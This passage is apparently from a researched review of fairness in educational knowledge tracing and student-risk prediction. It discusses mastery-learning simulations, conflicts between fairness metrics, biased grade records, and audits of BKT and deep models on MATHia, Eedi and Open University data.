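In the worked example, suppose the tutor initially considers learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05 equally likely. The answers right, wrong, right, right are somewhat more probable at the higher rate, so its weight rises to 63%. The combined estimate is 0.63 × 0.96 + 0.37 × 0.84, or about 0.92, so practice continues. Four answers are little evidence of how fast this student learns, but B²KT assumes that the same parameters apply to a student on every skill, so it gathers more evidence as the student works through a course.

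The researchers tested this on 200 simulated slow learners and 200 fast ones, with the same parameters that Doroudi and Brunskill had used. These are the results for a course of 20 skills and a threshold of 0.95:

| Model behind the tutor | Skills slow learners acquired | Their exercises | Skills fast learners acquired | Their exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learners' BKT parameters | 64.2% | 289 | 97.2% | 121 |
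| Pooled BKT | 94.5% | 467 | 99.7% | 170 |
| Slow learners' BKT parameters | 97.6% | 493 | 99.9% | 184 |
| B²KT | 96.7% | 493 | 96.7% | 120 |

By far the worst result came from using fast learners' parameters for slow learners, who then acquired only 64% of the skills. Raising the threshold to 0.998 increased this to 95%, but fast learners then needed 175 exercises instead of 121. A company that fits its model only to fast learners could do much more harm than one that fits it to all students together.

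B²KT closed the gap between the groups, but slow learners gained only about two percentage points compared with the pooled model, while fast learners lost three points and did 50 fewer exercises. Most of the benefit was time saved by students who were already doing well. When there was only one skill to teach, B²KT did no better than the pooled model at closing the gap, because it had too little evidence about each student.

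Tschiatschek and colleagues also tested B²KT on students with a learning rate of 0.18, which was not among the possibilities it considered. With one skill, these students learned it 98.8% of the time. With 20 skills, they learned 94.2% of them, compared with 97.8% under their true parameters. More evidence seems to have slightly worsened the results, probably because the model settled on the nearer of two wrong possibilities. Real students are also unlikely to learn every skill at the same rate, which would weaken the method's main advantage.

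### Equal AUCs and unequal teaching

Another of their simulations is the most direct challenge to audits based on AUC. Students in one group have a learning rate of 0.1 and guess correctly 40% of the time, while those in the other have a learning rate of 0.3 and guess correctly 20% of the time. The researchers found a BKT model that predicted both groups' answers about equally well, then used it to teach them 20 skills.

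| | Group 1 (slower) | Group 2 (faster) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, shared model | 0.672 | 0.673 |
| Skills learned, shared model | 28.7% | 74.7% |
| Exercises, shared model | 61 | 64 |
| AUC, each group's true model | 0.739 | 0.671 |
| Skills learned, true model | 96.1% | 96.4% |
| Exercises, true model | 308 | 105 |

The shared model gave both groups about three exercises per skill, although group 1 needed about 15. An audit would probably still approve it, because the AUC gap between the groups was 0.001. The true models would look biased in the same audit, with a gap of 0.068, although tutoring based on them taught both groups almost equally well. Equal AUCs are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an equitable tutor.

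But the shared model's parameters are too extreme for any sensible developer to use, and a basic check would have caught them. Its learning rate is 0.65 and its slipping rate is 0.4. Under the BKT equations, a student who answered six questions in a row wrongly would pass the 0.95 threshold, because the high slipping rate makes each error weak evidence against mastery and the high learning rate raises the mastery estimate after every question. The simulation proves that a model can pass an AUC audit and still lead to very unequal teaching, but it can't show how often this happens.

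A calibration test might also have caught it, since the slip rate caps the predicted chance of a right answer at 60% for students who would be right 90% of the time once they know the skill. The example is a stronger argument against relying on AUC alone than against all audits of predictions.

The same simulation included a tutor based on DKT. It chose each exercise to raise the average predicted chance of success and stopped when the predictions barely changed. Its AUCs were 0.676 for slow students and 0.655 for fast ones, but these did not show how badly it taught both groups. Slow students learned only 8% of the skills and fast students 10%, because the tutor kept teaching the same skill.

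Hounzinhin and colleagues extend the argument to statistical parity. Suppose one group knows less, and a developer adjusts the model to give both groups the same average prediction. The model now overestimates students in the group that is behind. A tutor that relies on these predictions gives them less help, sets them harder exercises and stops their practice sooner. The researchers' simulations suggest that a tutor's goal and how much help it can give matter more than whether its model predicts the same average for both groups.

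### Whether real students differ this much

In the simulations by Doroudi and Brunskill, a slow learner needs 20 exercises on average to learn a skill and a fast learner needs about three. If real students learn at rates similar to one another, using a single learning rate for all of them does much less harm.

Koedinger and colleagues reported in 2023 that students learn at similar rates. They studied 27 datasets from tutoring systems, online courses and educational games, with nearly 7,000 learners. Students started at very different levels. One at the 25th percentile of initial knowledge needed about 13 practice opportunities to reach 80% accuracy, and one at the 75th percentile needed about four. Learning rate made much less difference, with a student at the 25th percentile needing about eight opportunities and one at the 75th about seven. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found the same pattern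 in a large and diverse sample in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, and *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports that less prepared students in general chemistry learned at about the same rate as better prepared ones. If students differ mostly in where they start, BKT can correct much of its error within a few answers.

However, that evidence comes from the same kind of practice records whose fairness is in question. Tutors that use mastery learning let fast learners leave early, so long answer sequences come mainly from struggling students. Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, refitted the same statistical model to 26 of the 27 datasets, using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in initial knowledge stayed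 about the same. In nine datasets they also fitted short and long sequences separately, and the spread in learning rates for some of the short ones was many times the original estimate.

This makes the finding of near-identical learning rates less certain, but it doesn't show that learning rates differ sixfold, as they do in the simulations. A doubling would still leave most students' rates much closer together than that.

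### Tests with real students

Researchers can count superfluous exercises directly only in a simulation, where they know exactly when a student learns a skill. In a classroom they see only answers, but they can look at what students do later.

Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?*, studied 543 students using Rori, a mathematics tutor that runs on WhatsApp in several African countries. Students who finished a lesson with a BKT estimate of at least 0.98 got 83% of the next lesson's questions right, compared with 69% for those who finished between 0.95 and 0.98. Adjusting for differences between students and between problems shrank the gap to about four percentage points. The researchers suggest that some supposed over-practice may help students with the next skill. But the students with the highest estimates may simply have been stronger, since nobody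 assigned them to practice more.

If the extra practice does help, the superfluous exercises in the simulations are not all wasted, but they still take time. An earlier study cited by Zhang and colleagues put over-practice at up to 58% of all practice in a poorly tuned system. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025) proposes easing the trade-off by having the software complete the steps a student has already mastered and leave the rest of the problem to the student.

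The best evidence on the effects of stricter mastery rules comes from a randomized experiment on ALEKS, a commercial learning system with more than seven million users. In *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues randomly assigned topics a high or low mastery threshold. Students could meet the high threshold with three correct answers in a row and the low one with two. The system later tested students on randomly chosen topics they had mastered.

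The high threshold added about two actions per topic, such as answering a question or reading an explanation. After several weeks, students who had met it were less than two percentage points more likely to answer correctly (the overall rate was about 60%). Among students whose first answer on the topic had been wrong, the benefit was more than four points at first and then declined. Struggling students gained the most from the extra practice, which is consistent with the argument for equitable mastery.

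The high threshold also reduced mastery more among students who began with a wrong answer. Of these students, 77.0% mastered the topic under the high threshold and 79.9% under the low one, compared with 96.2% and 97.7% of those who began with a right answer. The comparison of later performance leaves out students who never reached mastery, so it probably makes the high threshold look slightly better than it is. Matayoshi and colleagues had no demographic data, so they could not tell whether either effect was larger for poorer or minority students.

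Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026), in *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, show that the same threshold also means different things in different models. They applied 12 thresholds to six models on four public datasets of real students' answers. On data from ASSISTments, a threshold of 0.80 would have let students advance in 89% of cases with BKT and in 11% with DKT. BKT estimates the chance that a student knows the skill, while DKT estimates the chance of a right answer, which guesses and slips keep below 1. Their BKT models predicted answers poorly, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57, so the exact percentages may not apply to a well-fitted system.

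Stricter thresholds did not reliably narrow the gap in later performance between previously strong and previously weak students. Where the gap shrank, it was partly because fewer weak students passed the threshold. In the most unequal case, the strongest quarter of students advanced 3.26 times as often as the weakest quarter. Doroudi and Brunskill's definition allows weaker students to practice longer, but many of them had not reached the threshold when these records ended. Past records can't show whether they would have reached it with more time or given up.

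*NUMI, Mastery Learning, and Short-Duration Math Practice* (2026), the plan for an experiment in Hamilton County middle schools, describes a more suitable design. The researchers randomly assigned students to practice with or without mastery rules and tested them a week later on both practiced and unpracticed topics. To check whether a tutor is equitable in Doroudi and Brunskill's sense, researchers would need to compare both delayed scores like these and practice time between groups of students.

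## How the choice of measure and outcome changes the verdict

Researchers who look only at predictions can still reach opposite verdicts on the same model, because the standard measures are based on different kinds of equality. Suppose a college has two groups of 1,000 students, and 400 students in group A and 200 in group B will fail. In both groups, the model flags 75% of the students who will fail and 10% of those who will pass.

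| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 80 |
| Missed | 100 | 50 |
| Share of the group flagged | 36% | 23% |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 65% |

This model satisfies equalized odds because its error rates are the same in both groups. However, a test for statistical parity shows a gap of 13 percentage points between the groups, and the share of flags that are correct differs by 18 points.

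Even the direction of the bias is open to argument. A larger share of flagged students in group B get a warning they don't need. But among the students the model did not flag, 16% of group A and 6% of group B will fail, so an adviser who relies on the flags overlooks more risk in group A.

### Why the measures conflict

The proof that these conflicts are unavoidable came from a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as White defendants. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings followed from the groups' different reoffending rates in the data, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

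The argument rests on one equation. Write $p$ for a group's base rate and PPV for the share of its flags that are right. FPR is the share of passing students whom the model wrongly flags, and FNR is the share of failing students whom it misses:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If PPV is the same in both groups but $p$ differs, FPR and FNR can't both be equal across them. An exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly, because its PPV is 1 and its FPR is 0 whatever the base rate.

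The college could ask for a model whose flags are right 83% of the time in both groups. If that model still missed 25% of failing students in each group, it would wrongly flag 3.75% of group B's passing students and 10% of group A's. If it instead wrongly flagged 3% of passing students in each group, it would catch 60% of group B's failing students but only 22.5% of group A's. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to let PPV differ and keep the error rates equal, as the original model did. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) also favors equal error rates. However, Chouldechova was considering high-risk ratings that lead to harsher penalties, and the case for equal error rates is less clear when a flag leads to tutoring.

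Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated within each group.
- Students who will fail have the same average score in both groups.
- Students who will pass have the same average score in both groups.

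All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let $x$ be the average score of failing students and $y$ the average score of passing students. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate $p$, the share of students who fail, so $px + (1-p)y = p$, or $y = p(1-x+y)$. If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, this can hold for two different values of $p$ only when $y=0$ and $x=1$, which is perfect prediction.

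If 40% of students in group A and 20% in group B fail, the risk scores are calibrated in each group, and failing students average 0.60 in both, then passing students must average about 0.27 in group A and 0.10 in group B. Group A's passing students therefore get higher risk scores on average than group B's, even though both pass.

The result applies to any way of producing scores, including a human adviser's judgment. It also holds approximately, so a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Equal base rates make it possible to meet the conditions but don't guarantee that a model will.

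Neither exception applies to most models in this literature, because their AUCs are well below 1 and base rates often differ by ten points or more. In Virginia, for example, Black students failed to complete 31% of their courses and White students 20%. If a model had the error rates in the worked example, its flags would be correct about 77% of the time for Black students and 65% of the time for White students.

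Two groups with different failure rates can have calibrated scores and identical ROC curves, so that their AUCs are equal and ABROCA is zero. A single threshold can still fall at a different point on the curve for each group. In the group with the higher failure rate, it then correctly flags a larger share of failing students and wrongly flags a larger share of passing students. This helps explain why audits based on AUC, such as those of MATHia and the Infinite Campus warning system, tend to report small gaps, while audits that count wrong flags, such as the one by Gándara and colleagues, report large ones.

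Some studies find a disparity on one measure but not on another. *Predicting Early Dropout* (2021) reports similar AUCs across groups but, on one measure, higher error rates for foreign students and students admitted with lower grades. The study counted AUCs as equal if they differed by less than 20%, so 0.80 for one group and 0.65 for another would count as equal. In *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success*, Lee and Kizilcec (2020) found gender and racial bias in one model on two of their three measures, but not on the third.

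### Comparing whole distributions of predictions

AUC and ABROCA depend only on how a model ranks students within each group. Suppose a model gives every student in group A who fails a 0.2 chance of passing and every student who passes a 0.3 chance, while the corresponding predictions in group B are 0.7 and 0.8. The model ranks students perfectly within both groups, so ABROCA is zero. But with a cutoff of 0.5, it predicts that everyone in group A will fail and everyone in group B will pass.

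Verger, Lallé and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Model “MADD”?*, proposed the Model Absolute Density Distance to detect such differences. An auditor rounds each predicted probability, for instance to the nearest 0.01, and finds the share of each group at each value. MADD is the sum of the differences between those shares:

$$\text{MADD} = \sum_k \bigl|d_{0,k} - d_{1,k}\bigr|$$

Here $d_{0,k}$ is the share of the first group at the $k$th value and $d_{1,k}$ is the share of the second group. In the example above, the groups have no values in common, so MADD is 2, its maximum.

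Verger and colleagues tried MADD on models that predicted who would pass two Open University courses. In a social science course, they compared students from more and less deprived areas. A logistic regression had an ABROCA of only 0.03 but a MADD of 1.85, meaning the two groups' distributions of predictions overlapped by less than 8%. A decision tree also had an ABROCA of 0.03, but its MADD was 0.85. An auditor using only ABROCA would have had no reason to prefer either model.

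They report that the logistic regression favored students from the more deprived areas. That result may come from a coding mistake, because they treated low bands of the deprivation index as the better-off areas. In Dang and colleagues' version of the same university's data, students in the low bands got fewer high marks than the rest, which suggests that those bands are the poorer areas.

A high MADD also doesn't show that the difference is large enough to matter. If a model gave everyone in one group a 0.70 chance of passing and everyone in the other 0.71, MADD would be 2, although hardly any decision would change. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets* (2025) also uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's. In this example it would be only 0.01. The decision tree's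 MADD may be lower partly because the model produced few distinct probabilities, which makes the two groups' predictions more likely to coincide.

MADD also doesn't use the students' actual outcomes. In the college with failure rates of 40% and 20%, a perfect model would have a MADD of 0.4, because it would correctly predict failure for more of group A. The researchers acknowledge this in their later *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness with the MADD Metric*. They recommend MADD when historical bias makes the recorded outcomes untrustworthy, and a measure such as equalized odds when a difference between the groups is acceptable.

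Like ABROCA, MADD can't be negative, so chance inflates it in small samples. If predictions for two groups of 100 students are drawn from the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1, MADD will average about 1 when the scale is divided into 100 steps and about 0.3 when it is divided into ten. The later study provides a procedure for choosing the step size. Applying it to the original courses changed the published values only slightly, so the contrast between the two models does not depend on the original step size of 0.01.

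### Reducing three outcomes to two

A student who has not graduated by a given date may have dropped out or may still be enrolled. Combining these outcomes as "not graduated" can hide errors. Suppose each of two groups has 100 students who will still be enrolled. The model wrongly predicts that 20 in each group will graduate, and that 40 in one group and 20 in the other will drop out. An auditor who checks only "graduated" against "not graduated" will find the same error rate for both sets of students, because a wrong prediction of dropout counts as correct.

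Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, measured the effect on a dataset that records students as dropped out, enrolled or graduated. They divided the students into four groups by gender and international status and trained a random forest to predict all three outcomes. Then they trained separate models on each two-way version. The figures are the largest gaps between any two groups, averaged over ten test sets:

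| Measure | All three outcomes | Dropped out or not | Enrolled or not | Graduated or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Equalized odds | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Share of predictions that are right, by predicted outcome | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

A college that predicted only dropout would report an equalized odds gap about half as large as the three-outcome gap. For overall accuracy, two of the two-outcome versions have larger gaps than the three-outcome version. Grazioso and colleagues attribute the 0.40 figure partly to the small share of students still enrolled, about 18%. The model trained to identify these students correctly classified 92% of the other students but only 42% of the enrolled ones, so its accuracy for each group depended on the share of that group still enrolled.

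Some of the larger three-outcome gaps result from how the researchers calculate them. They report the worst gap across all outcomes and pairs of groups, so adding outcomes creates more chances of finding a large one. Each test set also held only a tenth of the students, so some combinations of gender, international status and outcome must have contained very few. The table shows that combining outcomes changes the answer, but the gaps in its first column are probably larger than the true ones.

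A model that predicts three outcomes can occasionally satisfy fairness measures that conflict when there are only two. If groups have different base rates, a useful yes-or-no model can't meet both statistical parity and equalized odds. With three outcomes, two groups could have the same graduation rate and differ only in how many of the remaining students drop out or stay enrolled. A model that can't tell those two kinds of student apart could meet both standards because it misses the difference between the groups, but it wouldn't help a college trying to prevent dropout.

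The European Union's AI Act will require checks for bias in high-risk systems from December 2027. Grazioso and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify which measure to use or how to divide the outcomes, so a developer could meet the requirement with a test that hides a disparity by dividing outcomes into only two categories.

### Moving the mark that counts as success

The cutoff that turns marks into a yes-or-no outcome can also change the verdict. Dang and colleagues repeated their audit of four knowledge tracing models on Open University data with three different cutoffs. When they counted a mark of 40 or more as correct, all four models showed a significant gap between men and women, with ABROCAs of 0.032 to 0.039. At 60, no model showed a significant gap, with ABROCAs of 0.007 to 0.014. At 70, all four gaps were significant, with ABROCAs of 0.015 to 0.019. The gap between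 students from more and less deprived areas was significant for every model at 40 but for none at 70.

The gap may not have disappeared at 60, because the highest value there (0.014) is almost the same as the lowest significant value at 70 (0.015). The results at 40 are also less certain than their size suggests. Only about 4% of the test marks, roughly 1,100, were below 40, and ABROCA is inflated when one outcome is rare. Some of the p-values were as high as 0.045, and those results would probably not have remained significant under the correction for multiple tests that Dang and colleagues applied to their main audit. Three of the four gender gaps at 70 remained significant after that correction.

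The appropriate cutoff also depends on how the predictions will be used. A tutor trying to prevent failure needs to know whether the model works at 40, the official pass mark, while a tutor choosing students for harder work may care more about 70. An audit at 70 includes more low marks, but it can't show whether the model identifies failing men and women equally well. Dang and colleagues recommend stating the cutoff along with the result. An auditor could also choose the cutoff before seeing any results, so that the results can't influence the choice.

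Some other studies defined "at risk" as a grade below B, and others as a grade or average below C. Each definition produces different base rates, and so a different amount of conflict between the measures. Using graduation as the outcome still requires choosing a deadline, even though it looks more objective. A six-year limit counts a part-time student who finishes in seven years as a failure, just like someone who left in the first term.

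### When the recorded outcome is biased

All these choices assume that the records are accurate. Kizilcec and Lee warn that college grades may not reflect real differences in success, because unequal access to learning resources, anxiety about confirming a stereotype and prejudice among graders can lower the marks of disadvantaged students. Using grades to measure success is also a judgment, since a college might also value community service or other achievements.

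These influences call for different responses. If a student learned less because they couldn't afford the textbook, a low grade may accurately reflect what they know, and a prediction of that grade could help a college decide whom to support. If a grader marked good work down, the grade is wrong, and an audit that relies on it is wrong too.

Suppose that in the worked example, prejudiced grading caused 100 of the 400 recorded failures in group A, while group B's grades are accurate. The model flagged 75% of those 100 students and 75% of the other 300 who failed.

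| | Group A, recorded grades | Group A, fair grades | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who fail | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Failing students flagged | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Passing students wrongly flagged | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 63% | 65% |

With fair grades, both original verdicts change. The model no longer satisfies equalized odds, because it wrongly flags passing students in group A almost twice as often as those in group B. The large gap between the groups in how often flags are right nearly disappears. Someone who had only the recorded grades could not detect either change.

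Chouldechova acknowledges the same problem with COMPAS, because the records show only the reoffenders who were caught. If the police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, an audit of the predictions may be misleading.

An auditor can calculate statistical parity and MADD without the grades, but neither measure shows whether the grades are biased. To find out, a college needs evidence from outside the records. For example, other staff could re-mark a sample of work without seeing the students' names.

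## What averages hide in knowledge tracing

A knowledge tracing model can be equally accurate for two groups overall but less accurate for one of them on particular skills. Suppose it overestimates one group's mastery of fractions by ten points and underestimates the same group's mastery of geometry by ten points. The errors cancel in the average, but those students stop practicing fractions too early and geometry too late.

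Research on deep models is poorly suited to detecting what averages hide. Krivich, Hooshyar and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Deep Knowledge Tracing (2015-2025)*, reviewed 84 studies, of which 90.5% relied mainly on AUC and 82.1% used the ASSIST family of datasets. They warn that deep models rely on the most common patterns of answers. Such a model may predict that a student has a rarely practiced skill simply because the student does well in general.

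### Weaker readers in a mathematics tutor

Stinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*, looked for hidden gaps in MATHia. They fitted BKT to the 50 skills that the most students had completed, using records of 8,549 students in a northeastern American school district (4,733 from 2021–22 and 3,816 from 2022–23).

Stinar and colleagues had no reading scores, so they estimated reading ability from how students handled MATHia's introductory lesson, which teaches them to use the software in 36 steps. One step asks for an animal whose name begins with "e", and the expected answer isn't "elephant", so almost everyone has to request a hint and read it. The estimator predicts whether a student will pass the state's English test, based on whether the student got each step right first time, the number of attempts, the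 hints requested and the feedback messages received. They classed the lowest quarter of each grade as "emerging readers".

The classification of students as weaker readers is imperfect. *Generalizing Predictive Models of Reading Ability in Adaptive Mathematics Software*, by Almoubayyed, Fancsali and Ritter, tested a similar estimator in two districts. Its AUC was 0.80 in the district that supplied the training data and 0.76 to 0.78 in the other. When trained in a southeastern district and used in a midwestern one, it was markedly less accurate for non-white students than for white students, and for boys than for girls. Some students classified as weaker readers in the MATHia audit therefore probably read well, and some of the other students probably don't. Such errors usually make a difference between groups look smaller than it is.

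Another flaw could make the difference look larger, because the estimator takes hint requests into account and BKT counts an answer as wrong if the student asked for a hint first. Students who often ask for hints may look like weak readers and score lower in mathematics, even if they read well.

### Errors in opposite directions

Stinar and colleagues measured average error with the root mean square error (RMSE). To compute it, they squared the difference between each predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), averaged the squares and took the square root. The RMSE was about 0.39 overall. The two groups' RMSEs differed by 0.003 in 2021–22 and by 0.001 in 2022–23, and neither difference was statistically significant.

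But the average predictions were wrong in opposite directions:

| School year | Group | Right first answers | Average prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | Weaker readers | 68.7% | 70.8% | 2.1 points too high |
| | Other students | 77.6% | 75.2% | 2.4 points too low |
| 2022–23 | Weaker readers | 67.3% | 67.9% | 0.6 points too high |
| | Other students | 74.8% | 73.3% | 1.5 points too low |

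In 2021–22 the actual gap between the groups was 8.9 points, but BKT predicted 4.4. The figures for 2022–23 are less reliable, because the two average predictions differ by 5.4 points, which is outside the paper's own 95% interval for that difference (3.2 to 4.5). Doroudi and Brunskill recount that Corbett and Anderson noticed the same pattern when they introduced BKT.

RMSE can't reveal this pattern, because squaring removes the sign of an error. It is also insensitive to errors of this size. If $p$ is the prediction and $y$ the outcome, the average squared error splits into two parts:

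$$\overline{(p-y)^2} = (\bar p-\bar y)^2 + \text{Var}(p-y)$$

The first part comes from predicting too high or too low on average. For weaker readers in 2021–22 it was 0.021², or 0.0004, out of a total of about 0.15. Correcting the overestimate completely would have lowered their RMSE by less than 0.001. AUC doesn't measure the overestimate either, so the nearly equal AUCs that Zambrano and colleagues found in the same software don't contradict these results.

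A two-point error has a modest effect on average. With the algebra values for guessing and slipping given earlier, the predicted chance of a right answer rises by 0.8 points for each point of estimated mastery, so overestimating that chance by 2.1 points means overestimating mastery by about 2.6 points. If the same error applies when practice stops at an estimated mastery of 0.95, about one in 13 weaker readers would stop practicing without having the skill, compared with the one in 20 that the threshold implies.

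On statistical parity, the same model looks biased against weaker readers, because it predicted success for them 7.7 percentage points less often in 2021–22. Stinar and colleagues describe this as a slight bias toward predicting lower knowledge. However, weaker readers did get fewer answers right, so a perfectly accurate model would also show a gap. Closing the gap by raising predictions for weaker readers would enlarge an existing overestimate, and MATHia would end their practice even sooner.

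That might do less damage than it seems. Stinar and colleagues cite research by Prihar and colleagues in which students learned more under a lower mastery threshold because they had time for more topics. Stinar and colleagues conclude that designers must choose between equal predicted rates of mastery and equally correct predictions, or compromise.

### Gaps on single skills

When Stinar and colleagues looked at skills separately, they found much larger differences. They counted 36 of the 50 skills as biased against weaker readers on statistical parity and 34 on average odds, which is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. These are the three skills for which they published details:

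| Skill | AUC | Statistical parity gap | Average odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric transform | 0.512 | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Identifying units | 0.809 | 17.5 points | 8.9 points |
| Apply exponent | 0.771 | 26.2 points | 18.1 points |

All the gaps disadvantage weaker readers. For the exponent skill, the published difference and ratio between the groups imply that BKT predicted success for about 41% of weaker readers and 67% of other students.

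Geometric transform is the fairest skill in the table, but the model predicts it poorly, with an AUC barely above chance. The model treats the groups alike because it predicts the same outcome for almost everybody. The figures imply that it predicted success for 99% of weaker readers and 100% of the others.

The count of 36 is also weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because weaker readers did worse overall, and even an accurate model would predict less success for them on most skills. Average odds is a better test because it uses students' actual answers, but it also tends to show a gap when one group succeeds less often. To show that BKT was wrong about the exponent skill, Stinar and colleagues would have to compare the predictions for each group with its actual answers on that skill, but they published that comparison only for all 50 skills together.

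A prediction can also be right for the wrong reason. A student may understand exponents but misread the question. BKT doesn't model reading, so it treats the wrong answer as evidence that the student doesn't know exponents. If the student keeps misreading such questions, the model will correctly predict more wrong answers, and MATHia will assign more practice on exponents, which doesn't address the misreading. Auditing the predictions would not reveal this. Stinar and colleagues suggest adding reading as a separate skill on the steps that demand it, so that the software could distinguish the two difficulties. They did not check which of the 50 skills in their study involved more reading.

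### Quick answers

Standard BKT also ignores how long a student takes. Day's (2023) undergraduate project at the University of Edinburgh, *An exploration of bias and fairness in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, examined whether this disadvantages poorer students. Day fitted BKT to the answers of 3,934 Eedi students aged 12 and 13 and tested it on another 984.

Day used runs of correct answers as a proxy for mastery. Among students who had ever answered three questions in a row correctly on a topic, the average mastery estimate was 32% higher for better-off students than for those eligible for income support. The gap was 13% among students with a run of five and 10% among those with a run of ten.

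These gaps probably exaggerate the bias. A student who once got three answers right in a row may have gone on to get ten in a row or to fail the next five questions, and better-off students reached the longer runs more often. The groups being compared therefore differ in what they know, and the gap shrinks as the standard gets stricter. Across all students, the average estimate was 30.3% lower for poorer students, who reached a run of ten 29.7% less often, so by that standard there was almost no bias.

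Day's explanation was that poorer students rush more, perhaps because they have less time or noisier homes. Better-off students gave 2.1 times as many answers in under a minute as poorer students did, but 3.4 times as many slower answers. Poorer students were also further behind in accuracy on the quick answers.

Day therefore made the slipping parameter depend on speed, multiplying it by 2.5 for answers given in under a minute, by 1.5 for those that took one to two minutes, and by 0.5 for slower ones. Suppose the model puts a student's chance of knowing a skill at 0.90, with a slipping parameter of 0.15 and a guessing parameter of 0.2. After a wrong answer and before the learning step, standard BKT lowers the estimate to 0.63. Day's version lowers it to 0.81 if the student answered in under a minute and to 0.46 if the student took more than two minutes.

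The gap fell from 32% to 18% among students with a run of three, from 13% to 6% with a run of five and from 10% to 6% with a run of ten. Accuracy improved against the loosest standard of mastery, hardly changed against the middle one and got worse against the strictest, where the mean squared error rose from 0.195 to 0.242. The new model gives all students higher estimates, which by itself tends to bring the groups' estimates closer together.

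Day treats the smaller gap as some evidence that ignoring speed caused the bias. But Day also replaced separate parameters for each topic with averages across topics, and reports that this change improved both accuracy and fairness. Without a version that used the averaged parameters but ignored speed, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from accounting for speed. Eedi also records times only to the minute. Dang and colleagues credit a later paper on the same idea, by Barrett, Day and Gal (2024), with reducing BKT's unfairness.

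Even if the method works as intended, its assumption may be wrong for some students. A quick wrong answer can come from a student who knows the skill but is rushing, or from one who doesn't know it and has given up. Treating the second student's answer as a slip would raise the estimate of their knowledge when it should fall, and practice could end too soon.

### Four deep models on two datasets

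Deep models learn their own patterns from the data, so they could pick up differences between groups that four fixed parameters miss. They could also learn the majority's patterns more thoroughly. Dang and colleagues trained four deep models on Eedi (15.9 million answers from 118,971 students) and on assessment records from the Open University (166,875 submissions from 19,822 students). The models were DKT; DKVMN, which uses an external memory; and SAKT and AKT, which use attention. The researchers kept a fifth of the students for testing.

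| Model | Eedi, AUC | Eedi, poverty gap | Eedi, gender gap | Open University, AUC | Open University, gender gap | Open University, deprivation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.765 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.840 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| DKVMN | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.841 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| SAKT | 0.757 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.839 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| AKT | 0.807 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.839 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

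The gaps are measured with ABROCA. On Eedi, every model predicted poorer students' answers less well, but there was hardly any difference between boys and girls. At the Open University, by contrast, predictions were less accurate for women than for men, but about equally accurate for students from deprived areas and other students. There was no significant gap by disability or previous education, although only 327 students in the test set had a recorded disability.

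Dang and colleagues take this as a warning against applying one audit's conclusions to another platform or another characteristic. The two datasets also measure disadvantage differently. Eedi records whether a child is eligible for free meals or similar support, while the Open University's deprivation index describes the area where a student lives, which may include well-off households. The Open University data also barely resembles tutoring data. Each student has about eight marks, and every assessment counts as its own skill. Predicting whether the next mark will reach 70 is closer to grade prediction than to deciding when a child should stop practicing fractions.

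Dang and colleagues then compared poorer and better-off students within individual skills, using AKT's predictions for the 195 Eedi skills with at least 100 test answers from both groups. The median ABROCA was 0.029, compared with a chance level of 0.018 from a permutation test. After correction for multiple tests, the gap was significant for 39 skills, and the largest was 0.122.

If AKT were equally accurate for both groups on every skill, only about two of the 195 skills should have p-values as low as those of the 39, so some skills probably do have real gaps. But Dang and colleagues present 39 as an upper bound, because for this analysis they shuffled individual answers rather than whole students, which underestimates the gaps that chance alone would produce. They describe the worst skill as more than five times as biased as the overall figure of 0.023, but this overstates the contrast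 because it compares the most extreme of 195 noisy values with an average over more than a million answers. ABROCA measures the size of a gap but not its direction, so the 39 may include skills on which poorer students got the better predictions.

### Whether more accurate models widen the gap

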